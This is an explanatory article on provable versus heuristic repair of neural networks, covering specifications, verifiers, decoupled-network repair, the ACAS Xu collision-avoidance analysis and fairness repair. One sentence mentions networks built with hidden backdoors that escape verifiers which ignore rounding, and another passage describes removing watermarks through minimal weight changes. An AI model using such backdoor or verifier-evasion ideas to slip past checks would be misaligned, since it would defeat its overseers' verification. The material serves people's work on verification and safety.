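# Guaranteed and best-effort fixes for deployed AI systems

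## What it means to fix an AI system, and what a guarantee covers

An AI system built with machine learning learns its behavior from examples, and some of its failures are discovered only after release. Repairing it means changing it so that a known failure stops and everything that worked before still works. A few repair methods provide a mathematical proof that the failure is gone on a stated set of inputs. Most only make the failure rarer, and developers have to test the system to find out by how much. A company choosing a fix, or a regulator judging one, first needs to know what "fixed" means in that case.

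*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a program that reads handwritten digits. It classifies 96.5% of clear images correctly, but only about 20% of images with artificial fog added. Suppose users have reported a hundred foggy images that the program misread. "Fixed" could mean that it now reads those hundred correctly. It could also mean that it reads each of them correctly at every density of fog, from none up to the amount in the reported image, which makes infinitely many images. Or it could mean that the program can handle bad weather in general, which is probably what the users had in mind.

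An engineer can write down the first two meanings exactly, but nobody has an exact description of the third. The digit fog is adapted from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) and differs in every image, so repairing a hundred images covers only a hundred fog patterns. Fog is also only one kind of damage. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), which supplied the foggy digits, includes 15 kinds, among them blur and spatter. Mu and Gilmer also trained a network on all but one of a larger pool of 31 kinds and tested it on the one they had left out. Average accuracy on the missing kind rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

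### A network small enough to check by hand

The digit reader is a neural network, a function with many adjustable values called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed formula, called the activation function, to the sum. A common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on a set of examples. No programmer writes the rule for telling a 3 from an 8, so there is no faulty line of code to correct when the network confuses them.

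Sotoudeh and Thakur explain their method on a network with one input *x*, between −1 and 2, three hidden units, and one output. The first hidden unit is active, meaning it outputs a positive number, only when *x* is below 0. The second computes ReLU(*x*) and the third ReLU(*x* − 1). For inputs above 0, the network's output is the third unit's value minus the second's. From 0 to 1, the third unit outputs 0, so the network's output is −*x*. From 1 to 2, both units are active, so the output is (*x* − 1) − *x* = −1.

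The graph of this function is made of straight pieces that meet at 0 and at 1. The intervals from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are its linear regions. The network is called piecewise-linear because its input space splits into finitely many such regions, and the output is a linear function of the input on each one. Every network that uses only ReLUs is piecewise-linear, including the digit reader, which has far more regions, in a space of 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Networks with smoothly curved activation functions are not piecewise-linear.

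The obvious way to fix a failing network is to train it more. Retraining starts again from the original data with the failing inputs added. It can take days or weeks, the original data may be confidential or lost, and the new network may make mistakes that the old one did not. Fine-tuning continues training the existing network on a small set of new examples. It takes much less computation, but the network may forget what it learned from the original data. Neither method proves anything about how the resulting network will behave.

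### Specifications and the two kinds of repair

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of which inputs are covered and which outputs are allowed for them. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines it as a set of pairs, each with an input set *X* and an output set *Y*. The network meets the specification if, for every pair, each input in *X* produces an output in *Y*. For the hundred reported digits, *X* is the list of images, and *Y* requires the correct digit to get the highest score.

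Repairing a network to meet such a finite list is called point repair. In the small network, a point specification might require an output between −1 and −0.8 at input 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at input 1.5. The network returns −0.5 and −1 at these inputs, so it fails both requirements. Region repair covers every input in a continuous set, such as a line, a box or a polytope (a flat-sided body in any number of dimensions). A region specification for the same network might require an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The requirement about every density of fog also calls for region repair, because the images between a clear digit and its foggy version form a line.

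A guaranteed repair, called provable repair in the literature, is a change to a model that comes with a proof that the new model meets a stated specification. A best-effort repair, called heuristic repair, is a change to a model, its instructions or its surrounding software that is supported by tests but not by a proof. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, noting that a network may still violate the required property after a heuristic repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines fixing in general as changing a model while "trying to make" it correct on a set of known errors. Fine-tuning, rewriting a chatbot's instructions and the software updates in American robotaxi recalls all fit that description.

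Whether or not there is a proof, someone has to measure what the change did. Sotoudeh and Thakur use three measures:

- Efficacy is the share of the inputs used for the repair that the repaired model handles correctly.
- Generalization is the improvement on similar failing inputs that were not part of the repair, such as foggy digits outside the reported hundred.
- Drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs unrelated to the failure, here the clear digits.

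Drawdown is a net figure, so it can hide new errors. Suppose the old model reads 900 of 1,000 clear digits correctly, and the patched model gains 50 of the other 100 but loses 50 of the 900. Accuracy is still 90% and drawdown is zero, but there are now 50 negative flips, which are inputs that the old model handled correctly and the patched model gets wrong. You and colleagues explain that these errors deserve separate attention because doctors who are used to a diagnostic model know its old weaknesses and may not notice new ones. Negative flips can affect even inputs that the old model classified with high confidence, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

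Published rates of negative flips are not always comparable because papers use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the flips by all inputs, which gives 5% in the example. You et al. divide by the inputs that the old model got right, which gives 5.6%. The gap is larger when the old model is less accurate.

### The guarantee belongs to the checked result

Anyone can check a fix for a finite list of inputs by running the repaired model on each one, so it is a mistake to judge such a fix by its method. If the model gets all hundred digits right, and always gives the same answer for the same input, the point specification holds, whether the new weights came from a guaranteed method or from ordinary fine-tuning. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments, plain fine-tuning got every listed image right, as did their guaranteed method.

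Running the model on sample inputs is not enough to show that it meets a specification over a whole region. For example, one specification requires the small network's output to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for all inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. A tester who tries 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 sees four acceptable outputs, yet at input 1 the output is −1, which violates the specification. More samples would have caught this error, but no number of samples rules out another one between them.

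The function is straight between its corners, and a straight piece takes its highest and lowest values at its ends, so it is enough to check the inputs 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Lowering the weight from the input to the second hidden unit from 1 to 0.8 changes the outputs at these inputs to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7. All three are within bounds, so every output in between is too. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm finds this same change and proves that it is the smallest one that works in that layer. An engineer who guessed 0.8 would have the same proof that the specification is met, because that proof doesn't depend on how the number was found.

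Verification, the general form of this check, proves that a given network meets a specification or refutes it with a counterexample. Boetius and colleagues distinguish a verifier, which finds a counterexample whenever one exists, from a falsifier, which searches quickly but may miss some. Finding no counterexample therefore proves that the network meets the specification only if a verifier has completed the search.

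A developer can therefore attach a verifier to any repair method. The developer repairs the network on the known counterexamples, runs the verifier, adds any new counterexamples to the list, and repeats until the verifier finds none. If the procedure finishes, the resulting network has a full guarantee, but the procedure is not guaranteed to finish. Boetius and colleagues proved that it terminates for some simpler models, such as linear regression, and that it can run forever on ReLU networks when the input set is unbounded. They left open whether it always terminates for the bounded input sets that occur in practice.

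Guaranteed methods come with assurances about the result before the repair begins. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents REASSURE, with theorems showing that any network it returns meets the specification, that it always finds a solution to the repair problems it is designed for, and that, with a suitable setting, its patch does not turn a correct region into an incorrect one. Such assurances are valuable to a developer with a deadline, but a regulator assessing a finished model needs the check on that model much more than details of the repair method.

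However, the check is hard to apply to large networks. According to Ma and colleagues, verifiers that always give a definite answer can handle networks of hundreds of neurons, and faster ones that sometimes give up can handle around 100,000. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on tasks that involve much larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar adjustable values). But some of the tasks for that classifier let only a single pixel vary, so network size alone is a poor guide to what verifiers can do. The competition's vision transformers, which are related to today's language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. The one benchmark that deals with sentences has about 4,000. Commercial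 language models have billions, and a proof that covers any interesting region of inputs is not currently feasible for them.

Verifiers also run out of time, leaving the user with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Some return wrong answers. The competition's organizers award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, a penalty that fairly reflects the damage a false proof can do.

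If a network has few inputs, developers can check it without a verifier. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes systems that round every input to a fixed grid before the network receives it. The region then contains a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can test each one, whatever the network's size or design. Each additional input multiplies the number of grid points, so this method is practical for a controller with five inputs but infeasible for an image.

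### What every guarantee leaves out

A proof about a line of foggy images does not cover images off the line. This limitation is hard to get around because the inputs that matter are the ones the system will receive in use, and these have no mathematical definition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the usual substitute, which is to draw a small region around each training example and hope that the regions together resemble the real inputs. Outside those regions, a guaranteed repair offers no more assurance than a best-effort one, and only tests of generalization and drawdown can show how it behaves.

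The specification may also be wrong, and a proof that the network meets it would still be valid. The fog requirement assumes that the digit stays legible at full density. Mu and Gilmer checked their images by eye; a developer who skipped this step could force a network to classify a gray smear as a 7. Translating requirements into a formal specification can introduce other errors. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input, which verifiers often treat as any number from 0 to 1, so the specification covers meaningless values like 0.97. The standard language for writing specifications had no formal grammar until this year's version, and according to Ladner and colleagues, competing tools differed slightly in what they accepted.

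Finally, the network is one part of a larger system. Verifiers mostly reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks compute with rounded ones. The 32-bit number closest to 0.8 is roughly 0.800000012, so at input 1 the small repaired network returns −0.800000012 and misses its lower bound by about a hundred-millionth. That error is harmless here, but Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. A proof about the network also doesn't cover cameras, image resizing or the program that acts on the output, and each needs its own argument before the proof can support any claim about the product.

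Bak and Tran showed how wide the last of these gaps can be. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype used 45 small networks to issue turn commands. Researchers have long verified properties of single commands, for instance that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran examined the whole loop, in which the aircraft turns, the situation changes and a network runs again a second later. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that responds instantly to commands and an intruder that flies straight. Their search usually took less than a minute to find flights that end in a near mid-air collision. In one of them, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's way when the system steers it back.

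They then proved that, under the same assumptions, a version of the system with rounded inputs is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. A limit like this on where, when or for what a system may be used is called an operating restriction. The other way to protect a system whose model nobody can fully guarantee is to add a runtime guard, a separate component that checks the model's output during use and overrides it when the system is about to violate a safety condition.

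## Turning a reported failure into a specification

An incident report describes a failure in words, for example that a car drove past a stop sign, but a repair method needs inputs and numerical limits. In the stop-sign example that Ma and colleagues give for their repair method, ProRepair, the engineer recovers the image that the network misread and requires the score for "stop" to be at least as high as the score for every other sign. The engineer can recover that image only if the system stored it exactly as the network received it. A bystander's photograph of the same sign is a different input, and a log that records only the car's decision contains no input to put in the specification.

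### Writing the requirement as inequalities

Sotoudeh and Thakur write the requirement as *A*·*N*(*x*) ≤ *b* for every covered input *x*, where *N*(*x*) is the network's list of outputs, *A* is a table of numbers and *b* is a list of limits. Each row of *A* and the matching entry of *b* give one inequality, and the network has to satisfy all of them. Keeping the small network's output between −0.8 and −0.4 takes two rows, which give *N*(*x*) ≤ −0.4 and −*N*(*x*) ≤ 0.8.

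The digit reader has ten outputs, *N*₀ to *N*₉, one score per digit. "Class 3 must score highest" becomes nine inequalities, one for each rival digit:

- *N*₀(*x*) − *N*₃(*x*) ≤ 0
- *N*₁(*x*) − *N*₃(*x*) ≤ 0
- *N*₂(*x*) − *N*₃(*x*) ≤ 0
- and the same for *N*₄ to *N*₉.

The row of *A* for the rival 8 has a 1 in the column for 8, a −1 in the column for 3 and zeros elsewhere. Every entry of *b* is 0, so a tie between 3 and 8 would meet the specification. Changing the entries to −0.01 rules out ties and leaves a margin for small rounding errors.

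This form cannot express "or". Suppose either 3 or 8 would be acceptable for a smudged digit. If the scores for 3, 8 and 5 are (1, 0, 0.9), the output is acceptable because 3 has the highest score. Scores of (0, 1, 0.9) are also acceptable because 8 has the highest. But their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), which is unacceptable because 5 has the highest. A set of outputs defined by linear inequalities always contains the average of any two of its members, so no choice of *A* and *b* describes this requirement exactly.

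A ban such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' at short range" has the same problem, because it holds if any one of the other four advisories scores higher, a four-way "or". One solution is to choose in advance which advisory should score highest, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did for a collision-avoidance rule that allowed two advisories. This makes the specification stricter than the original rule.

### Choosing the inputs

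The engineer must also decide how far the specification should extend beyond the reported inputs. The simplest choice is to cover only those inputs, which takes 900 inequalities for the hundred foggy digits. This makes sense when exactly the same inputs will come back, but a camera almost never records the same image twice.

A small neighborhood around each reported image contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. This requirement can be written in one line of mathematics, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that it takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard language for specifications. That is too long to review by eye. Newer languages, such as Vehicle and CAISAR, let engineers write the short version and generate the rest. Regulators should ask to see the short version.

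Verified neighborhoods can also fail to cover new inputs. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that verified neighborhoods around the training images contained 0% of the test images in the standard set of handwritten digits. In their example, a handwritten 1 is farther from its nearest training image than from a doctored image that the network reads as an 8, so a neighborhood large enough to reach the new digit would also include a failure.

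A third option is a family of inputs that share a cause, such as the line from a clear image to its foggy version, (1 − *t*)·clear + *t*·foggy, with *t* between 0 and 1. The line extends much farther than a neighborhood, but in only one direction. It also requires the clear image, which researchers have because they add the fog by computer. A developer with a foggy picture from a customer's camera has to find or make a clear version.

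When the inputs are physical quantities, the specification can come from a rule of the domain. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a collision-avoidance network must advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is beyond a certain distance and below a certain speed. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine rules for its networks. Such rules are the best choice when available because they cover situations that nobody has reported yet.

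### Requirements about pairs of inputs

Some requirements compare a model's outputs on different inputs without specifying which output is correct. For example, a lender may require that a loan decision stay the same if the applicant were ten years older, even without knowing whether she deserves the loan. The form *A*·*N*(*x*) ≤ *b* cannot express this because it deals with one input at a time. Earlier versions of VNN-LIB could express it only with special tools. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds specifications that apply a network more than once.

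*REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repairs networks to meet requirements of this kind. For every input *x* in a region, no permitted change Δ may move the output by more than ε, so ‖*N*(*x*) − *N*(*x* + Δ)‖ ≤ ε. This property is global robustness if Δ can be any small change, and a form of individual fairness if Δ changes only a sensitive attribute such as age.

If the output changes a lot between two nearby inputs, the function must be steep somewhere between them. Each linear region has a single slope, so REGLO can search for steep regions instead of pairs of inputs. It then finds the smallest change to the last layer's weights that brings those regions within the limit. This change may make other regions steeper, so REGLO repeats the search. Fu and colleagues prove that for piecewise-linear networks the process ends and the final network meets the requirement on the whole input region.

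Their experiments did not go that far. On a German credit dataset, they found steep areas by random sampling and repaired 30 of them. Under the specification, changing an applicant's age should move the output by at most 0.01. Across all ages, the upper bound a verifier could prove on this movement fell from 12.5 to 0.29. The repair made the network much fairer and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point, but the network still did not meet the specification, because an automated search found a pair whose outputs differed by 0.028.

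Even a network that met that requirement could treat two similar applicants differently, because scores 0.01 apart can fall on opposite sides of a loan cutoff. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind ProRepair, presents a method called ProF that requires identical decisions. The team took 100 people from the training data. For each one, ProF proves that the repaired network gives the same decision to that person and to anyone who would differ from them only in the sensitive attributes.

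ProF first computes bounds on the network's internal values for the group and adjusts the earlier layers to bring these bounds closer together. It then solves for the smallest change to the last layer that puts the entire group on one side of the cutoff. Either side is acceptable, so the constraint contains an "or", which ProF handles with an extra yes-or-no variable for each of the 100 people. These variables make the problem harder to solve than one with inequalities alone.

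In nine tests on four datasets, an average of 9.2% of the 100 people received unequal treatment before the repair, and none did afterward. The proof covers only those people, but in the full datasets the share still fell from 10.6% to 0.43%, and average accuracy dropped by 2.27 percentage points.

### Perception and language

All of these specifications describe their inputs with numbers. Any driver knows that a car must stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, the rule at issue in one of the American robotaxi recalls, but nobody has a formula that separates camera images that show such a bus from those that do not. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) makes the same point with dogs, arguing that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network. The lack of such formulas is probably one reason why verification research still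 deals mainly with small changes to a given input, a focus that *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) criticizes.

Researchers have tried to replace the missing formula with something a computer can evaluate, such as a second network. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), one network steers a car and another recognizes stop signs. The specification can require the car to slow down whenever the second network detects a sign. If both networks miss a sign, the specification is satisfied even though the car drives on, so the two need different training data. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues attached a similar learned detector to an Audi network that computes where the car should go next.

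*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. The paper's rules have the form "if the model predicts this class, then this concept is more strongly present than that one". One violation could have come from a fault in CLIP or from a specification that covered too many inputs, so it gives little help to a developer who needs to know whether a product is safe.

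Simulators allow a more exact definition because their settings specify where each pedestrian stands. "Avoid every pedestrian" then becomes a precise requirement for simulated images, as *CAMUS* (2019) proposes. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a decoder, a function that turns a description of a scene into an image. If the verifier finds a scene that the perception system gets wrong, the decoder can produce an image of it. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checked a driving network against rules such as "always predicts a right turn if the image indicates one", using a polytope to represent the images in question. These proofs apply to generated images, so someone still has to show that real images are similar enough.

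Geng and colleagues used activity inside the network to define the specification's input set. Images of the same digit tend to activate many of the same units, so the set can consist of the inputs that fit this shared pattern. Patterns that they could verify covered up to 84% of the test digits. Choosing how strict to make a pattern is difficult. One shared by all the zeros in the training data fits 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set, but it also fits 20 images of other digits. A stricter pattern fits only one image of another digit, but just 775 zeros. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns that use as few units as possible, because these cover more inputs.

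For repair, this approach has a serious weakness because the pattern comes from the network that failed. If that network confuses school buses with trucks, the specification may contain the same error. Changing the early layers also changes which inputs fit the pattern.

Failures in language are harder still to specify. Some requirements can be stated precisely. A language model gives a score to every possible next piece of text, so a developer can require "No" to score highest after one particular prompt, or ban an exact string such as an employee's phone number. But whether a reply misleads the user depends on the facts, on what the user already believes and on what the reply leaves out, and no formula over the text captures all that. Inputs are hard to specify too. Geng and colleagues ask whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should count as the same, and they leave the question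 open. Developers can test a model by collecting prompts and having people, or another model, judge the replies, but a proof would first require everyone to accept the judging model as the definition of "misleading".

### How a bad specification shows itself

If a specification is too narrow, new failures of the same kind appear on inputs just outside it. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit reader with a guarantee covering 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy one. On a separate set of 10,000 foggy digits, the repaired reader's accuracy was 65.5% at best.

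In a similar case from the ProF experiments, Ma and colleagues tested a best-effort fix that trains the network on copies of each record with the sensitive attribute changed. They then widened the definition of "similar" to allow a small difference in one other attribute, such as one hour of work per week. Under that definition, an average of 4.8% of the 100 people were treated unequally after the fix, compared with 4.7% before it.

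Constraints can also contradict one another. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a developer requires a network to label every image within 0.5 of a reported 3 as a 3, and every image within 0.5 of a reported 8 as an 8. The image halfway between the two falls in both groups, so the network would have to label it as both a 3 and an 8. No network can satisfy this specification if it rules out ties.

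A solver will report that such a repair is impossible, but it can report the same for a consistent specification if the layer being changed cannot satisfy it. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to correct an image classifier's output on 752 photographs by changing a single layer. Their solver found a repair in seven of the ten layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the last. The seven repairs show that the specification was consistent, so the two impossible cases were due to the choice of layer.

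A repair is most dangerous when it satisfies the specification but leaves the hazard in place, because every check against the specification will pass. Setting the last layer's weights to zero always satisfies REGLO's requirement, because everyone then gets the same score. Fu and colleagues look for the smallest change partly to keep the network useful. Both fairness definitions hold an applicant's other attributes fixed, so a network could satisfy them and still penalize people for living in a district where most residents belong to one race.

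*AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications from labeled data and scores them on accuracy, how much of the input space they cover, and how tightly they limit the output. These scores can reveal that a specification is too loose to be meaningful, but not whether it addresses the hazard in the incident report. Someone who understands the hazard has to check that, ideally before the repair begins, by trying to describe a dangerous system that would still meet the specification.

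## Guaranteed repair for a list of inputs

Checking a repaired network against a list of inputs is easy. Finding weights that pass is much harder, because even a single weight can affect the output irregularly.

### What happens when one weight changes

In the small network with three hidden units, the third unit computes ReLU(*x* − 1), so it switches on at input 1. If an engineer doubles the weight from the input to this unit, the unit computes ReLU(2*x* − 1) instead. On the rightmost piece of the graph, the output changes from a constant −1 to *x* − 1. The border of that piece also moves from 1 to 0.5, so the inputs between 0.5 and 1 get a new formula too.

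Because the borders move, the output at a given input doesn't change at a constant rate as the weight changes. At input 0.75, raising the weight from 1 has no effect until it reaches 4/3, when the unit switches on and the output starts to rise. A layer of a hundred units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, each with its own formula. Changing two layers at once is even harder, because the unknown changes in one layer multiply those in the other.

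### Searching for weights with a verifier

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, changed only one layer and used a verifier to search for the new weights. Verifiers normally search for inputs, but here the input is fixed, so the values that reach the chosen layer are known. The unknown weight changes can then serve as the inputs of a new network whose output matches the modified network's. The verifier searches for changes, none larger than a limit δ, that produce the required output. Repeating the search with different limits narrows down the smallest δ that works.

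Each listed input needs its own copy of this new network, and the verifier has to handle all the copies together. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and it gets exponentially harder as the network grows. Changing only the output layer is much easier. No ReLU comes after that layer, so the outputs are linear in its weights, and the task becomes minimizing a linear cost subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle well.

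Goldberger and colleagues also tried to make a collision-avoidance network obey a whole safety rule by alternating repair and verification, but they gave up after several days. Sotoudeh and Thakur later cited this as a method that could repair only three points in a few days. That is a little unfair, because the program was verifying the whole rule when the team stopped it. This attempt is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to repair three points.

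Another of their experiments shows that even the smallest possible change to a network's weights can greatly alter its behavior. Vendors sometimes train a network to give odd answers to a few secret images, called watermarks, so that they can recognize copies of it. Removing a watermark is mathematically the same task as repairing a failure, since both require changing the answer to a listed input. The team took a digit reader with 100 watermarks and computed the smallest change to its output layer that would remove one of them. When they minimized the largest adjustment to any single weight, average accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97% to 87%. When they minimized the total size of all the adjustments instead, accuracy fell to 94% on average, but to 56% in the worst case. This may be a harsher test than repairing an ordinary failure, because vendors want watermarks to be hard to remove.

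### The decoupled network

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided the exponential search by changing the network's design. Their decoupled network contains two copies of the original, called channels. The activation channel works just as the original did, but is used only to determine which units are on. The value channel computes the output. Each unit in the value channel passes on its sum, whether positive or negative, if the matching unit in the activation channel is on, and outputs zero otherwise.

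As long as the two copies are identical, the decoupled network gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The engineer then changes one layer of the value channel and leaves the activation channel alone, so each input turns on the same units as before and the borders don't move. For any given input, the value channel only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a linear function of the weights in the changed layer.

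The full procedure is:

1. Copy the network into an activation channel and a value channel.
2. Choose one layer of the value channel.
3. For each listed input *x*, compute how strongly each output responds to each weight in that layer. These numbers form a table *J*, called the Jacobian.
4. Write the new output as *N*(*x*) + *J*·Δ, where Δ is the list of weight changes, and insert it into the specification. This gives *A*·(*N*(*x*) + *J*·Δ) ≤ *b*, in which only Δ is unknown.
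5. Give the inequalities for all listed inputs to a linear-programming solver, which finds the smallest Δ that satisfies them.

The method also works for smoothly curved activation functions such as tanh. Each unit in the value channel then uses the tangent to the curve at the point where the matching unit in the other channel is operating. The tangent touches the curve there, so the unchanged copy still matches the original exactly, and because the tangent is a straight line, every later step is linear. In theory, the method covers all the common activation functions, but Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that the original software supports only piecewise-linear ones.

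### A repair worked by hand

The earlier point specification requires the small network to output a value between −1 and −0.8 at input 0.5, where it currently returns −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at input 1.5, where it currently returns −1. Suppose the engineer changes the first layer of the value channel. Let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from the input to the second and third hidden units, and let Δ₄ be the change to the constant −1 inside the third unit. The first hidden unit is off at both inputs, so changing its weight would not affect either output.

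At input 0.5 only the second unit is on, and at 1.5 the second and third both are. The requirements become:

- −1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8
- −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

The first line requires Δ₂ to be between 0.6 and 1. A larger Δ₂ would lower the output at 1.5, which is already too low, so 0.6 is the best choice. The second line then requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ to be at least 1.7. Each unit of Δ₃ adds 1.5 to this sum and each unit of Δ₄ adds only 1, so the smallest total change is Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5, or about 1.133, and Δ₄ = 0. The new outputs are −0.8 and −0.2.

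Both outputs are exactly on a limit, as is typical when a repair makes the smallest possible change, so the specification needs a margin for rounding. This solution minimizes the sum of the changes, but that is only one way to define the smallest repair. Minimizing the largest single change would give Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = Δ₄ = 0.68, a different network that meets the same specification.

The same changes would not repair the original network. With a weight of 2.133, its third unit would already be on at input 0.5, and the output there would be about −0.73, which is outside the limits. In the decoupled network, the activation channel keeps that unit off.

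### What the solver's answer proves

If the solver returns a solution, the decoupled network meets the specification on every listed input, and no smaller change to that layer would have been enough. If it reports that no solution exists, no change to that layer of the value channel can meet the specification. When fine-tuning fails, by contrast, the developer cannot tell whether different settings would have worked. The linear program can also be solved in polynomial time, so its running time grows far more slowly with problem size than a verifier's does.

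When the decoupled method reports "no repair", however, another layer may still work, and so may a repair that moves the borders, which this method never does. Tao and colleagues give an example with three inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, in one linear region of a network. The output must be at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3, and at most 0.5 at 3.5. On a straight line, the value at 3 is the average of the other two, so it can be at most 0.45. The decoupled method must therefore fail, whichever layer the engineer chooses. Tao and colleagues' own method, which can move the border, found a repair.

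### The SqueezeNet experiment

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to correct SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters, on a list of 752 photographs. They kept nine of its classes, on which it classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly. The list came from a collection of natural photographs that such classifiers often get wrong. In one of them, SqueezeNet mistook a fox squirrel for a sea lion with 99% confidence. It classified only 18.6% of the 752 photographs correctly. The repair must satisfy 6,016 inequalities, because the correct class has to score higher than each of the eight others on every photograph.

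They tried to repair each of ten layers separately, using lists of four different lengths. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole network with two settings. Drawdown is in percentage points.

| Photographs | Layers repaired | Drawdown, best layer | Drawdown, worst repaired layer | Drawdown, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 and 10.2 |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
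| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 and 13.8 |
| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 and 15.4 |

The last row is missing three layers. Two had no repair, and the solver ran out of time on the third. With all 752 photographs, repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 13.4 to 15.4 points. The repair took eight and a half minutes, and fine-tuning took 82 or 153 minutes, depending on the setting.

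A developer does not know in advance which layer is best to repair, and trying them all one after another took over four hours. Repairing the worst layer lost 58.8 points, although it was the fastest repair. It came with the same guarantee as repairing the best layer, that every listed photograph would be correct with the smallest possible change to that layer. Later layers generally did better, so they are a sensible place to start. The 5.3 figure is probably a little optimistic, because it is the best of seven results on the same set of about 500 photographs.

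Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried fine-tuning only one layer and stopping early. This caused no drawdown but repaired very little, with at most 19.4% of the 752 photographs classified correctly.

The experiment did not measure generalization, so nobody knows whether the repaired SqueezeNet is any better on difficult photographs that were not on the list. The researchers had no way to collect similar photographs for a test because the listed ones have no common feature.

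### What the guarantee added

Ordinary fine-tuning also got all 752 photographs right, so the guaranteed repair had no advantage on the listed inputs. It did provide a definite answer for each layer the solver finished, and a minimal change. The lower drawdown was a test result, and no theorem guarantees it.

A lookup table can also meet a point specification. Tao and colleagues stored the correct answers to 100 foggy digits in a table that overrides the network whenever one of those exact images appears. Building it took less than a second, and it had no drawdown and no generalization. On the same list, the decoupled method improved one network's accuracy on other foggy digits by 23.3 points, with a drawdown of 2.1. A deeper network gained 9.2 points, with a drawdown of 9.6. The method's guarantee does not cover this generalization, which is its only advantage over the lookup table.

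More recent work on transformers supports the same conclusion. Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) compared *RepTran*, their best-effort method, with three versions of PRoViT, a guaranteed method for image transformers. One version of PRoViT simply fine-tunes until every listed image is correct, which is all a point guarantee requires. It was much faster than RepTran and fixed 10% more of the failures not on the list, but it also broke 20% more predictions that had been correct. The version that relies entirely on a linear program found no solution within 30 minutes in five of the nine tests on the dataset with more classes.

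The third version fine-tunes briefly and then solves a linear program. It fixed 5% more unlisted failures than RepTran and broke 20% fewer correct predictions, but took 51% longer. A developer who can spare the time might well prefer it. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to PRoViT, because Ishimoto and colleagues applied it to a larger block inside the network, and it was designed to change only the final layer.

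### The limits of point repair

The decoupled method changes one layer at a time. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest repairing several layers in turn, or repairing them together by solving a harder type of optimization problem, but they tested neither.

The repaired network also has a different architecture from the original. A simple implementation doubles the network's size, but a better one stores only the original network and the changed layer. In Tao and colleagues' tests, a decoupled digit reader took 0.35 seconds to process 10,000 images, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original. The slowdown is tolerable for most uses, but software built for ordinary networks, including verifiers, may not work with the new architecture. The method also ran out of memory on two image classifiers with 60 million and 144 million parameters, even with a list of only 50 photographs.

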